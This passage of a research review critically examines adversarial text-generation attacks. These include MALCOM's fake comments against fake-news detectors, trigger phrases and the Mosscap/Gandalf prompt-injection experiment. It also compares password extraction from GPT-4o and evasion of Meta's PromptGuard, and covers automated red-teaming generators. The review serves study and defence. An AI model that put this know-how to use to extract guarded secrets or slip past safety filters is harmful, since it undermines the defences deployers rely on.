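Le and colleagues used two collections of articles with Twitter comments: GossipCop, with 4,792 celebrity news stories, and PHEME, with 5,476 rumours and other reports about breaking news. They counted an attack as successful if the detector labelled the article real. Against the detector used in training, MALCOM succeeded 98 per cent of the time on GossipCop and 97 per cent on PHEME. Against five other detectors not used in training, it succeeded 88 to 96 per cent of the time on GossipCop and 76 to 89 per cent on PHEME.

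Several conditions favoured the attack:

- A baseline row, presumably the detectors without any attack, already shows success rates of 42 to 65 per cent, because detectors label many articles real anyway.
- The detectors were weak, with accuracies between 61 and 78 per cent.
- In the main tests the articles had no other comments. When they had up to 20, MALCOM still succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time against the detector used in training, with four malicious comments for every ten existing ones.
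- All the detectors had trained on the same data as the one that guided the generator. Le and colleagues name this as a limitation.

MALCOM provides the clearest comparison of a discriminator's reward with a target's. Le and colleagues trained four versions on GossipCop, with and without the "style" losses (the discriminator and the headline loss) and with and without the attack loss:

| Training | BLEU (higher is better) | NLL-gen (lower is better) | Attack success |
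|---|---|---|---|
| MLE only | 0.645 | 1.664 | 39.2% |
| MLE and style | 0.741 | 2.032 | 43.4% |
| MLE and attack | 0.740 | 2.639 | 98.6% |
| All losses | 0.759 | 2.520 | 98.1% |

The style losses raise the attack success rate by 4 percentage points when the target gives no feedback and lower it by half a point when it does. The target's feedback raises the rate by 55 to 59 points. Without feedback, the comments do about as well as the baseline of 41.6 per cent for this detector, so learning to write realistic comments barely helped the generator fool it. On PHEME, adding the style losses lowered success against the detector used in training from 100 to 97 per cent.

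The style losses mattered once Le and colleagues put a filter in front of the detector to remove comments with more than one suspicious spelling or too little connection to the article. The version without style losses then lost much of its success. (They give the reduced rate as "0.64%", but probably mean 64 per cent, since most of their other results are fractions.) The full version did best of the attacks compared. Training without the style losses also ended in mode collapse, with a few words repeated. That version's BLEU was still well above that of MLE alone, so BLEU again didn't reflect the collapse. The table doesn't separate the effect of the discriminator from that of the headline loss, so we don't know how much the discriminator contributed to these benefits.

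Online workers recognised a machine-written comment 61 per cent of the time, and 54 per cent of the time when they saw it beside a human one. Le and colleagues found neither figure significantly better than guessing. But the first comes from 46 responses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 75 per cent, so it doesn't show that people can't tell the difference.

### One phrase for every input

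Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, used an ARAE to look for a trigger, a single phrase that misleads a classifier when placed in front of any text of a given class. Earlier trigger attacks had searched for one word at a time and yielded gibberish. Song and colleagues instead searched the ARAE's space of random numbers using the gradient of the classifier's loss, which requires full access to the classifier. They kept the search close to its starting point so that the decoder would still produce fluent phrases. They made 256 attempts and chose the phrase that best combined low classifier accuracy with a high probability under GPT-2, a pretrained language model.

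One target was an LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows its accuracy with different eight-word triggers, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Trigger | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 82.6% |
| Best of 256 random ARAE phrases | 43.2% | 39.7% |
| Best of 256 random strings of words | 41.6% | 20.1% |
| Gradient search through the ARAE | 27.0% | 8.6% |
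| Gradient search over words, no GAN | 15.5% | 2.9% |

The ARAE makes the attack weaker. Random words did more damage than random ARAE phrases, and gradient search over words did more than gradient search through the ARAE. Using the target's gradient accounts for much of the attack's success, since it lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 31 points more than random ARAE phrases did. Even the "random" triggers used some feedback from the classifier, because Song and colleagues tried 256 of them on it and kept the best.

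In return, the ARAE made the triggers more natural. Workers judged 44 per cent of the texts with an ARAE trigger to be natural, compared with 23 per cent for the word search and 83 per cent for real text. This was partly because GPT-2 was used to select the triggers. When Song and colleagues left GPT-2 out of the selection, accuracy on negative reviews fell slightly further, to 7.7 per cent, but the average loss per token under GPT-2 rose from 6.65 to 8.88, which makes a typical token about nine times less probable. Selection with GPT-2 was not enough by itself, because the word search's triggers became no more natural with the same number of attempts and the same selection rule.

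Song and colleagues excluded a list of sentiment words from the triggers so that a trigger would not simply change a review's sentiment. They asked the workers whether the text was natural but did not ask whether negative reviews were still negative, so they did not directly check that the precaution worked.

They also attacked an entailment classifier by placing triggers in front of the hypothesis, and these results are much weaker evidence. Accuracy on entailed hypotheses fell from 90 per cent to zero, but a random string of eight words had the same effect. Song and colleagues conclude that such examples are easy to attack, but a simpler explanation is that the added words changed the correct label. If a photograph shows smiling children, it follows that children are present, but not that a man was jailed and children are present, so a classifier that stops answering "entailment" is right.

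Contradictions make a fairer test, because a hypothesis that contradicts the premise still does so after an unrelated claim is added. On these examples, the ARAE trigger reduced accuracy from 80 to 27 per cent, while the best random phrase from the ARAE reduced it to 43 per cent. The attack therefore causes real errors, but at a lower rate than the results for entailed hypotheses suggest.

### Target feedback without a GAN

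Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, trained an attack generator without any discriminator. One of their targets was a dependency parser, a program that finds, for each word in a sentence, the word it grammatically depends on. Almost any rewriting changes the correct analysis, so they could not require the old answer to remain correct. They used two other parsers, B and C, to estimate the new one. With $f$ for the agreement between two analyses of the rewritten sentence $x'$, the main part of the reward is

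$$s(x') = -f(y_A, y_B) - f(y_A, y_C) + f(y_B, y_C)$$

where $y_A$ is the target's analysis. The reward is high when B and C agree with each other but not with the target. (The paper describes $f$ as a difference, but the signs only make sense if it measures agreement.) GPT-2 supplied a second reward for fluency, and an automatic measure of similarity in meaning supplied a third. The generator was a sequence-to-sequence network that trained with REINFORCE, as Wong's did, and the target returned only its analyses.

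A sentence counted as a success if the target got at least one word wrong. The automatic measure took the other parsers' shared answer as correct and left out sentences on which they disagreed. For 50 generated sentences, trained volunteers marked the errors themselves. Han and colleagues ran the same experiment on a tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on:

| Share of sentences with an error | Unaltered | Word replacement | Generator |
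|---|---|---|---|
| Parser, automatic | 40.7% | 71.7% | 89.0% |
| Parser, checked by people | | 64% | 72% |
| Tagger, automatic | 45.7% | 71.6% | 89.0% |
| Tagger, checked by people | | 16% | 52% |

The automatic figures overstate the attack's success. Unaltered sentences count as successes more than 40 per cent of the time, and the success rate against the tagger fell from 89 per cent to 52 per cent when people checked the results. The generator still beat word replacement in every comparison. In the parser experiment, volunteers rated the fluency of its sentences 3.84 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for word replacement and 4.64 for the original sentences. They did not rate whether the sentences kept their meaning, and one printed example changes fund managers who are "ready" into investors who are "interested".

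Han and colleagues worked on a different task from the GAN studies, so comparing their success rates doesn't establish which kind of generator is stronger. Their work shows that a generator can learn an attack from target feedback alone, with a fixed language model replacing the discriminator to keep the text fluent. Their generator produced usable sentences while Wong's collapsed, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the fluency reward.

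### Keeping the true label

Because an adversarial example must keep its correct label, the success rate for $N$ texts $x_i$ that the classifier $f$ first labels correctly as $y_i$, with rewritten versions $x_i'$, should be

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{valid}} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\big\{i : f(x_i') \neq y_i \text{ and people still label } x_i' \text{ as } y_i\big\}$$

If a generator changes the prediction for 80 of 100 reviews, but 30 of those 80 now express the opposite opinion, the valid rate is 50 per cent. The classifier classified those 30 new reviews correctly.

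Training on the target's response makes this problem worse. A good classifier responds to meaning, so the easiest way to change its answer is often to change the meaning. Xu, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) that turning "the movie is great" into "the movie is awful" reliably changes a sentiment classifier's output but is useless as an attack. Wong's strings of business vocabulary fail in the same way. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) points out that too many innocent words can stop a message from being spam.

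Xu and colleagues measured how much safeguards help. They trained an autoencoder to rewrite restaurant and other business reviews from the website Yelp, with gradients from the target classifier and no discriminator. They then added three safeguards and tuned each version until the target's accuracy was roughly 75 per cent, so that the attacks were about equally strong:

| Version | Original sentiment kept | Unclear | Reversed |
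|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 12% | 80% | 8% |
| Aims for a narrow win over the classifier | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| Also uses word vectors that separate opposites | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| Also copies most words from the original | 68% | 30% | 2% |

Without safeguards, most of the outputs had no clear sentiment, so a wrong prediction meant little. The largest gain came from lowering the generator's target from complete classifier confidence in the wrong label to something like 60 per cent, which reduced the incentive to rewrite the opinion itself. Even the best version failed to keep the sentiment in about a third of cases. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Morris and colleagues in which the success rates of existing attacks dropped by more than 70 percentage points under stricter requirements for meaning and grammar.

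A discriminator can also help generated text keep its intended label. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained a VAE to write reviews from scratch, with a separate discriminator for each class. When the goal is a negative review that the target classifies as positive, one discriminator pushes the generator toward text that resembles real negative reviews, while the target's response pushes it toward text the target classifies as positive. They added the discriminators because people would otherwise usually not give the reviews their intended label.

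This makes the discriminator more useful than one that only checks whether text looks realistic, but it doesn't guarantee that a generated review has the intended label. The discriminator is also a network trained on labelled examples, and it may rely on the same superficial word patterns as the target. A review could then pass the discriminator and fool the target while human readers disagree with both. Only people, or a much better model than the target, can check the label.

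### How far the results carry over to newer models

The targets in these experiments were small models trained for a single task. The newest design was BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. Song and colleagues developed their film-review triggers against the LSTM, then tested them on a BERT classifier. Its accuracy dropped by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones, so the triggers did not depend entirely on one design. None of the studies attacked a classifier built on a current large language model.

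*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) treats the ARAE search as an improvement on earlier trigger attacks because it generates all the words of a phrase together. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) objects that Xu and colleagues' generator needs the target's internal weights during training, which an outside attacker rarely has. These judgements about the designs don't show how often the attacks would succeed today.

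The experiments suggest that success rates would be lower against a stronger classifier. Wong's generator exploited a filter that ignores word order, MALCOM was tested against detectors that were often wrong even without an attack, and Zhao and colleagues had to change sentences more as their classifiers became more accurate. But these experiments all used old models, so the published success rates can't be extrapolated to current ones.

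## The main experiment on chat systems: SeqGAN and RelGAN trained on Mosscap

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Attacks with LSTM-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Rashid, Bollis and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of how well GAN-written text works against a chatbot rather than a classifier. The researchers work at MIT, at universities in Madrid and Texas, and at the research institute of the Brazilian bank Itaú, which funded the study. They trained SeqGAN and RelGAN on messages that people had written to get a password out of a chatbot. Each GAN then wrote 5,000 new messages. The researchers compared these with the output of a small pretrained language model and with the original human messages.

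They concluded that GANs are a cheap source of effective attacks, and that these attacks differ from a language model's in ways that could help an attacker. Some of the GANs' messages worked, but against GPT-4o, RelGAN's worked only half as often as the language model's. The study did not measure the cost of the GANs or the benefit of combining them with a language model.

Neither GAN received chatbot responses during training, so the best success rate to expect from either is roughly that of the human messages.

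### The Mosscap messages

The security company Lakera made the game Mosscap for a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON 31 hacker conference. It is a variant of Lakera's better-known game Gandalf, in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password it is meant to keep secret. Lakera published 278,945 of the Mosscap players' messages.

Rashid and colleagues chose these messages because they all have the same aim. In a more varied collection, each message targets a chatbot with its own instructions, so success means something different each time. For example, a bank's app assistant breaks its instructions if it gives opinions on rival banks, whereas a chatbot that recommends banks is supposed to give such opinions.

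To remove near-duplicates, they turned each message into a vector, looked up its 50 nearest neighbours, and deleted those with a cosine similarity above 0.95. They also dropped messages shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 150. This left 52,316 messages for training and 15,732 for testing. They call this a 70-30 split, but these counts work out to 77-23.

The procedure didn't select for messages that had worked, so the generators learned from failed attempts as well as successful ones. The threshold of 0.95 is also lenient. Many of the remaining messages begin alike and differ only towards the end, though lower thresholds would have left fewer than 40,000. A message can therefore be in the training set while a close variant is in the test set, and a generator that had memorised the first would seem to have learned to write messages like the second. Rashid and colleagues compared the generated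 messages only with test messages, so they can't rule out copying from the training set.

### The three generators

Rashid and colleagues trained both GANs with *TextGAN-PyTorch*, a public toolkit for comparing text GANs, and mostly kept to the original papers' training schedules. The language model was the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2.

| | SeqGAN | RelGAN | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
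| Generator | LSTM with 32 units | Relational memory with one slot and two heads of size 256 | Pretrained transformer |
| MLE on Mosscap | 120 epochs | 150 epochs | 3 epochs |
| Adversarial phase | 200 epochs | 3,000 epochs in the text, 2,000 in the appendix | None |

The term "LSTM-based" in the paper's title applies only to SeqGAN, because RelGAN's generator uses a relational memory instead of an LSTM. RelGAN ran with a maximum inverse temperature of 100, a setting that favoured quality over diversity in Nie and colleagues' tests.

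Llama was fine-tuned on the Mosscap messages with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's existing weights and trains small matrices added to some of its layers. Llama had already learned English in pretraining, whereas the GANs had to learn it from the 52,316 messages. Because of this difference, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GAN training, though it is still a fair one for an attacker choosing between tools.

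The appendix lists a maximum length of 20 tokens for SeqGAN and 150 for RelGAN. If the program used these values, SeqGAN could not write messages longer than 20 tokens, which could explain part of its poor results. However, the toolkit may have replaced them. The same appendix gives the Mosscap vocabulary size as 0, which can't be the value used, so the toolkit presumably calculates the size from the data and may do the same for the length. *JSDGAN_instructor.py* (William, 2019), the toolkit's training script for another GAN, takes both values from one shared settings module, which is compatible with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

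The three SeqGAN messages printed in the paper are 5 to 9 tokens long, counting punctuation. All three are shorter than any message in the training data, so a limit of 20 tokens can't be SeqGAN's only problem.

### Measures of quality and diversity

With the whole test set as references, a BLEU score can combine matches from many different messages. Prompt attacks come in very different kinds, such as role-playing games and puzzles with letters, and Rashid and colleagues wanted to count a message as good if it resembled a single real one. They therefore proposed average max-BLEU. For generated messages $g_1, \dots, g_m$ and reference messages $r_1, \dots, r_n$, it is

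$$\text{average max-BLEU} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} \; \text{BLEU}(g_i, r_j)$$

For example, suppose the references are "a cat sits on a mat" and "a dog sits on a bench", and the generated sentence is "a cat sits on a bench". Each of its word pairs occurs in at least one reference, so the usual BLEU-2 is 1.00. The closest single reference is the first, which contains five of the six words and four of the five word pairs, so max-BLEU-2 is $\sqrt{5/6 \times 4/5} \approx 0.82$.

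The study used BLEU-4 and compared each generated message with 1,000 random test messages. It calculated self-BLEU by averaging the BLEU score over pairs of generated messages, whereas the usual method scores each message against all the others together.

BERTScore compares vectors that represent words in their context instead of matching exact words, so a paraphrase can still score highly. Rashid and colleagues calculated it in the same two ways. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words.

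| | SeqGAN | RelGAN | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average max-BLEU (higher means closer to real messages) | 82.2% | 90.4% | 87.8% |
| Average max-BERTScore (higher means closer to real messages) | 38.3% | 61.7% | 47.4% |
| Average self-BLEU (lower means more diverse) | 92.4% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Average self-BERTScore (lower means more diverse) | 1.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| Type-token ratio | 79.3% | 83.4% | 80.0% |

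The BLEU values are not credible. Changing one word in the middle of a 20-word message lowers its BLEU-4 against the original to 0.86. RelGAN's average of 0.904 would therefore mean its typical message was almost a word-for-word copy of one of 1,000 randomly chosen test messages, but copies that close should get a BERTScore far above 61.7 per cent.

RelGAN's self-BLEU score is even harder to believe. It is 97.69 per cent in the paper's table and 98.57 per cent in the text. Even the lower figure, as an average over pairs, would mean that nearly any two RelGAN messages were almost identical, and at most 2.3 per cent of pairs could score zero. But no two of the three RelGAN messages printed in the paper share a four-word sequence, so all three pairs score zero by the standard formula. The most likely cause is an error in the calculation, but the code is not public.

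The BERTScores are more plausible. Scores near zero for pairs of messages suggest the rescaled version of the measure, in which unrelated sentences score about zero. The BERTScores also rank the three generators in the same order as the BLEU scores do, so the order may be right even if the BLEU values are wrong. If so, RelGAN's messages were the closest to real ones and the least varied, as its maximum inverse temperature would suggest, while SeqGAN's were the least like real messages and the most varied.

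The type-token ratio is weak evidence of diversity. Five thousand messages of 20 words contain 100,000 words, and no generator trained on this data could make 83 per cent of them different, so the ratio must have been calculated for each message and then averaged. It therefore measures how rarely a message repeats its own words. A generator that wrote one message 5,000 times would score 100 per cent if that message repeated no word.

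None of these five measures is given for the human messages. Those messages all ask for a password, so they must resemble one another to some extent. Without their scores, it's impossible to tell whether a self-BERTScore of 25 per cent is too high or whether one of 1 per cent is too low.

Rashid and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade 200 messages from each source on grammar, spelling and whether the content was understandable. Llama's messages had the best grammar and spelling of all, including the human ones. Llama's and RelGAN's messages were both nearly as understandable as the human messages. SeqGAN's were worst on all three criteria, especially grammar.

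### Results on Gandalf

Gandalf has seven levels with known defences and a final level whose defences are secret. Rashid and colleagues left out the final level and describe the other seven as follows.

| Level | Defence |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | The chatbot has instructions not to reveal the password |
| 3 | A filter removes direct disclosures of the password from the reply |
| 4 | A GPT model checks the message and the reply |
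| 5 | A blacklist blocks certain words in the message |
| 6 | A GPT model blocks messages related to the password |
| 7 | All of the above |

The researchers drew 50 messages at random from each source, sent them to every level, and judged the replies by hand. Overall, Llama did slightly better than RelGAN, which did better than SeqGAN. Llama also beat the human messages at levels 1, 2, 3 and 7, while RelGAN had the best result at level 4. From level 3 onwards, all the sources had success rates of around 10 per cent. Level 6 was easier than levels 3, 4 and 5, which is not surprising, since only level 7 combines the earlier defences.

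These differences are too small to interpret. Five successes in 50 give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 21 per cent. If one source had five successes, another would need about 14 for a standard test to find a significant difference.

Rashid and colleagues give a lot of weight to RelGAN's lead at level 4, which they take as a sign that RelGAN may exploit weaknesses in defences built on generative models. But if all four sources were equally good, each would have a one-in-four chance of leading at any given level and, assuming independent levels and no ties, about a 76 per cent chance of leading at least once in levels 3 to 7. The true chance is probably somewhat lower because the same 50 messages went to every level, but one lead in five levels is still weak evidence. Level 6 also uses a GPT model as a defence, and the paper reports no similar lead for RelGAN there.

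The rule for success was also generous, counting any reply that revealed the whole password, some of its letters or a clue. Winning a level requires the whole password, so the rates are upper limits on how often the messages extracted it. The study needed a control, because ordinary questions might sometimes draw out a clue too. It had none, even though unaltered inputs had often counted as successes in the earlier experiments on parsers and fake-news detectors.

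Level 1 tests the chatbot's comprehension more than its security. Nothing at this level makes the chatbot refuse, so a message succeeds if the chatbot can interpret it as a request for the password.

### Results on GPT-4o

The GPT-4o test used more messages, 200 from each source. The only defence was an instruction not to disclose the password, and revealing any information about it again counted as a success. The intervals below are calculated for samples of 200, taking "over 20%" as 41 successes and "under 5%" as 9.

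| Source | Success rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human messages | Over 20% | 16 to 27% |
| Llama | 18% | 13 to 24% |
| RelGAN | 9% | 6 to 14% |
| SeqGAN | Under 5% | 2 to 8% |

Llama's lead over RelGAN is probably real. Llama had 36 successes to RelGAN's 18, a difference of 9 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7 points. RelGAN's lead over SeqGAN is less certain, and the results for Llama and the human messages are too close to show which did better.

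This is the pattern to expect from generators that imitate without feedback. Llama, a good imitator, succeeded about as often as the messages it learned from. RelGAN succeeded less than half as often as those messages, probably because it garbled details that mattered. SeqGAN, whose text was the hardest to understand, did worst.

Rashid and colleagues argue that coherence matters less in a prompt attack than in other text, and conclude that the GANs' poorer English did not weaken the attacks. The paper's GPT-4o results suggest otherwise, although the sources of the attacks differ in more than their English. Only the Gandalf results could support the conclusion, and those samples are too small to show that two sources are equally effective.

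They used the same request to have GPT-4o grade a message's language and to test whether the message made it reveal the password, which may also have affected the results. GPT-4o seems to have received each message partly as a text to assess, and this might have made it more or less likely to reveal the password than a chatbot would be. This applies to all four sources, so their ranking is more reliable than the success rates.

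OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with several newer models. The rates and the twofold gap between Llama and RelGAN may not hold for them.

### Results on PromptGuard

PromptGuard is a small classifier from Meta that labels a message as benign, a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Rashid and colleagues ran it on all the generated messages and the whole test set, so these results have much less sampling error than the others.

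| Source | Share flagged as an attack |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 99.57% |
| RelGAN | 99.19% |
| Human messages | 99.16% |
| Llama | 93.75% |

RelGAN's messages got past PromptGuard about as often as the human ones, and Llama's got past nearly eight times as often. (The paper reports that PromptGuard labelled 6.41 per cent of Llama's messages benign, but this and the 93.75 per cent add up to slightly more than 100.) Rashid and colleagues suggest that the GANs did badly because their output closely resembles their training messages, nearly all of which PromptGuard detects.

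A message has to both pass the filter and work on the chatbot, but the study did not test the two together. If passing PromptGuard were unrelated to success against GPT-4o, roughly 56 of 5,000 Llama messages and 4 of 5,000 RelGAN messages would pass the filter and draw out some information. The real numbers may be lower for both, since a message that doesn't look like an attack is often a weak one. Rashid and colleagues left for future work the question of how often PromptGuard flags harmless messages.

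### The missing comparison with MLE

Rashid and colleagues did not test either GAN's generator before adversarial training, so the results don't show how that training affected the attacks. Other researchers found that SeqGAN's adversarial training gave little or no improvement over MLE on benchmark texts.

The published settings suggest that the adversarial phase was a small part of the training. MLE updates the generator once per batch. SeqGAN trained on 52,316 messages in batches of 64 for 120 epochs, which is about 98,000 updates. RelGAN used batches of 16 for 150 epochs, or about 490,000 updates. In the adversarial phase, each generator took one step per epoch. If a step is a single update, as in Yu and colleagues' algorithm, SeqGAN's generator received 200 adversarial updates and RelGAN's received 2,000 or 3,000. RelGAN's learning rate in this phase was also one hundredth of its MLE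 rate.

SeqGAN's results are therefore probably close to what a 32-unit LSTM would achieve with MLE alone. RelGAN is harder to judge because its BLEU scores changed noticeably within the first 800 adversarial iterations in Nie and colleagues' experiments.

The comparison would have taken little extra work. *TextGAN-PyTorch* saves the models and a batch of sample texts at regular intervals, and William's script for the related GAN saves the MLE and adversarial versions separately. Rashid and colleagues could have generated 5,000 messages from the last MLE version of each GAN and sent a sample of them to GPT-4o.

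RelGAN's better performance than SeqGAN does not show that its training method is better suited to attacks. RelGAN's memory holds 512 numbers, while SeqGAN's LSTM has 32 units, so RelGAN would probably have written clearer messages even if neither had been trained adversarially.

### Do the GANs' attacks complement Llama's?

An attacker might still want a weaker generator if its messages worked where those from better generators failed. Rashid and colleagues argue that using both GANs and transformers would give an attacker a wider range of messages than either alone, because the two have different inductive biases, meaning that their designs lead them to learn different patterns from the same data.

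Rashid and colleagues turned the messages into vectors with a model trained to recognise paraphrases, then plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together. Llama's messages formed their own clusters, while those of the two GANs often fell in the same region. The generated messages did not cover the same areas as the test messages, and the researchers concluded partly from this that the generators had produced new attacks, or at least attacks with different content.

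The plots can't support a claim that strong. t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves the distances between groups or their sizes, so separate clusters may be less different than they look. The clusters may also reflect style. In the printed examples, both GANs write entirely in lower case while Llama uses capitals, and paraphrase models based on RoBERTa, like the one used here, treat capital and lower-case letters differently. Garbled text may also end up far from real messages simply because it is garbled, a possibility that Rashid and colleagues raise for SeqGAN. They later explain why PromptGuard catches the GANs' messages by citing the same plots as evidence that those messages are mostly similar to the test messages.

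They also say that RelGAN's messages were more diverse than Llama's, and suggest that this helped them get past some of Gandalf's defences. Only the type-token ratio puts RelGAN ahead, while self-BLEU and self-BERTScore both rank it as the least diverse of the three. SeqGAN was the most diverse by both of those measures and the least successful against Gandalf and GPT-4o, so diversity does not seem to have helped much.

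Even if RelGAN's messages did differ in content from Llama's, they would help an attacker only where Llama's messages were not enough on their own. At a level where each of Llama's messages has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, 50 of them will produce at least one success more than 99 per cent of the time, so adding RelGAN's hardly helps. RelGAN's messages would be valuable against a defence that stops nearly everything Llama writes, but the study found no such defence. PromptGuard came closest, and it caught an even larger share of the GANs' messages.

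A direct test would compare 200 messages from Llama with a mixture of 100 from Llama and 100 from RelGAN, and count how many different defences each set defeats. Rashid and colleagues did not run this test. They suggested training a GAN on a single kind of attack, since the mixture of kinds in Mosscap may have made it harder to learn any of them, but they found no large public collection of attacks sorted by kind.

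An attacker could also skip the generator and use the Mosscap messages directly, since they are public and worked more than twice as often as RelGAN's against GPT-4o. A generator is worth training if its new messages escape a filter that recognises the old ones, but RelGAN's messages did no better than the originals against PromptGuard.

### Was the GANs' cost advantage measured?

Rashid and colleagues say they study GANs mainly because of cost. They argue that even the smallest large language model needs so much graphics memory that many attackers can't run it, while a GAN can run on personal hardware. But they report no training times, memory use or prices. They trained all the models on the same kind of GPU, an Nvidia V100 with 32 GB of memory, and say that much weaker hardware would be enough for all of them, including Llama, not just the GANs.

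Their own set-up for Llama already needed little memory and computation. They stored its weights in four bits each, so a billion parameters take up about half a gigabyte. Their LoRA settings and the dimensions of Llama 3.2 imply that training updated only about 850,000 parameters. They made three passes over the data.

The GANs have fewer parameters, but parameter counts don't reflect all the computation and memory that training needs. SeqGAN needs rollouts, and RelGAN has to store a blend of the whole vocabulary at every position. The paper does not report the vocabulary size, but with 20,000 words, the blends for a batch of 16 messages at the maximum length would need 48 million weights, before any processing by the discriminator. Short adversarial phases limit these demands, and a trained 32-unit LSTM generates text with much less computation than Llama, but it is unknown whether a whole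 training run also takes less.

At the GPT-4o success rates, an attacker needs about 11 messages from RelGAN or about 6 from Llama for each success. Each extra message may cost money and gives the operator another chance to notice the attack.

### Replication

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the Mosscap experiment. Rashid and colleagues withheld their code, trained models and generated messages to avoid helping fraudsters, but published the training settings. The toolkit and the Mosscap data are public, so others could repeat the experiment approximately. To repeat it exactly, they would first have to find out how long RelGAN trained, which maximum length SeqGAN used and how the BLEU scores were calculated. Gandalf is an online service that Lakera can change, so even the original messages might get different results today.

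In *A Novel Black-Box Evaluation Method for Large Language Models*, Truong, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report that an attack including text from a modified SeqGAN succeeded in 38.3 per cent of 175 attempts. They did not test the attack without the GAN text, so how much that text contributed is unknown.

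## Red-teaming generators built on pretrained language models

The GANs in the Mosscap experiment imitated attacks and never received a reply from a chatbot. Wong's generator learned from its target's responses, but every run ended in mode collapse. Research on automated red-teaming helps show whether these problems are specific to text GANs or could affect any generator that trains against a score. Red-teaming means looking for messages that make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix it. Since 2022, researchers have trained pretrained language models to write such messages.

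### A pretrained writer and a reward from the target

The generator $\pi$ starts as a copy of a pretrained language model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It writes a message $x$, the target replies with $y$, and a classifier gives the reply a score $R(y)$, such as the probability that it is toxic. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, give the usual objective, which training maximises:

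$$\mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term penalises the generator for moving away from the pretrained model. It is the average of $\log(\pi(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x))$ over the generator's messages, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

SeqGAN also uses reinforcement learning, but it rewards text for resembling a collection of texts. In red-teaming, the reward depends on the target's reply, and the penalty replaces the discriminator in keeping the text readable. Each message gets one score when it is complete, without rollouts. If SeqGAN took its reward from a chatbot and used 16 rollouts for every token except the last, a 20-token message would require 305 replies, including one to the finished message.

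In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used several methods to train the same small generator, GPT-2, to attack Gemma-2b-it, Google's two-billion-parameter chat model. They then sent the generated messages to other models. They counted an attack as successful if Llama-Guard, Meta's safety classifier, gave the exchange a probability above 0.5 of being harmful.

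| Training of GPT-2 | Gemma-2b-it (the target in training) | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 3,003 harmful requests | 3.9% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, then MLE | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

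The GPT-2 model trained only to imitate harmful requests succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time, so pretraining alone was not enough. Using the target model's responses to train the generator raised the success rate much more, as it had for MALCOM's attacks on fake-news detectors.

### Reward training still narrows the output

REINFORCE had the highest success rate against Gemma-2b-it, but its messages were almost identical to one another. They failed completely against nine of the ten other models that Lee and colleagues tried.

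Reward training can also reduce variety that a generator already has. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, sorted messages into 154 kinds and measured what share of the kinds each generator produced. After training with REINFORCE, their generator's share fell from 60 to 58 per cent against Llama-3.1-8B, from 69 to 58 per cent against Gemma-2-9B and from 73 to 68 per cent against Qwen2.5-7B. None of these experiments used a discriminator, so the loss of variety is not specific to GANs.

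Hong and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the objective, which gives the generator no reward for finding more messages once it has a few effective ones. That is true without the penalty, but with it the best possible generator is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\big(R(x)/\beta\big)$$

where $R(x)$ is the average score of the replies to $x$. Suppose that two messages are equally natural and have average scores of 0.9 and 0.8. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best generator writes the first 73 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent, relative to each other. At $\beta = 0.01$, it hardly ever writes the second.

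A moderate penalty should therefore preserve some variety. If the generator still collapses, either the penalty was too weak or training missed the optimum. REINFORCE can easily miss it because it seldom samples unlikely outputs, as Choshen and colleagues found in translation models.

Hong and colleagues found that simple adjustments did not solve the problem. Increasing $\beta$ made the messages more varied but less effective. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 also increased variety, but by much less than their own method did.

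### Rewarding novelty

That remedy adds two kinds of term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The term with $\lambda_E$ rewards randomness. The novelty rewards $B_i$ compare a message with every message the generator has written so far in training. One is the negative of self-BLEU, which penalizes repeated wording, and the other is the negative of the cosine similarity between sentence vectors, which penalizes repeated meaning. The reward for an effective message therefore falls each time the generator repeats it.

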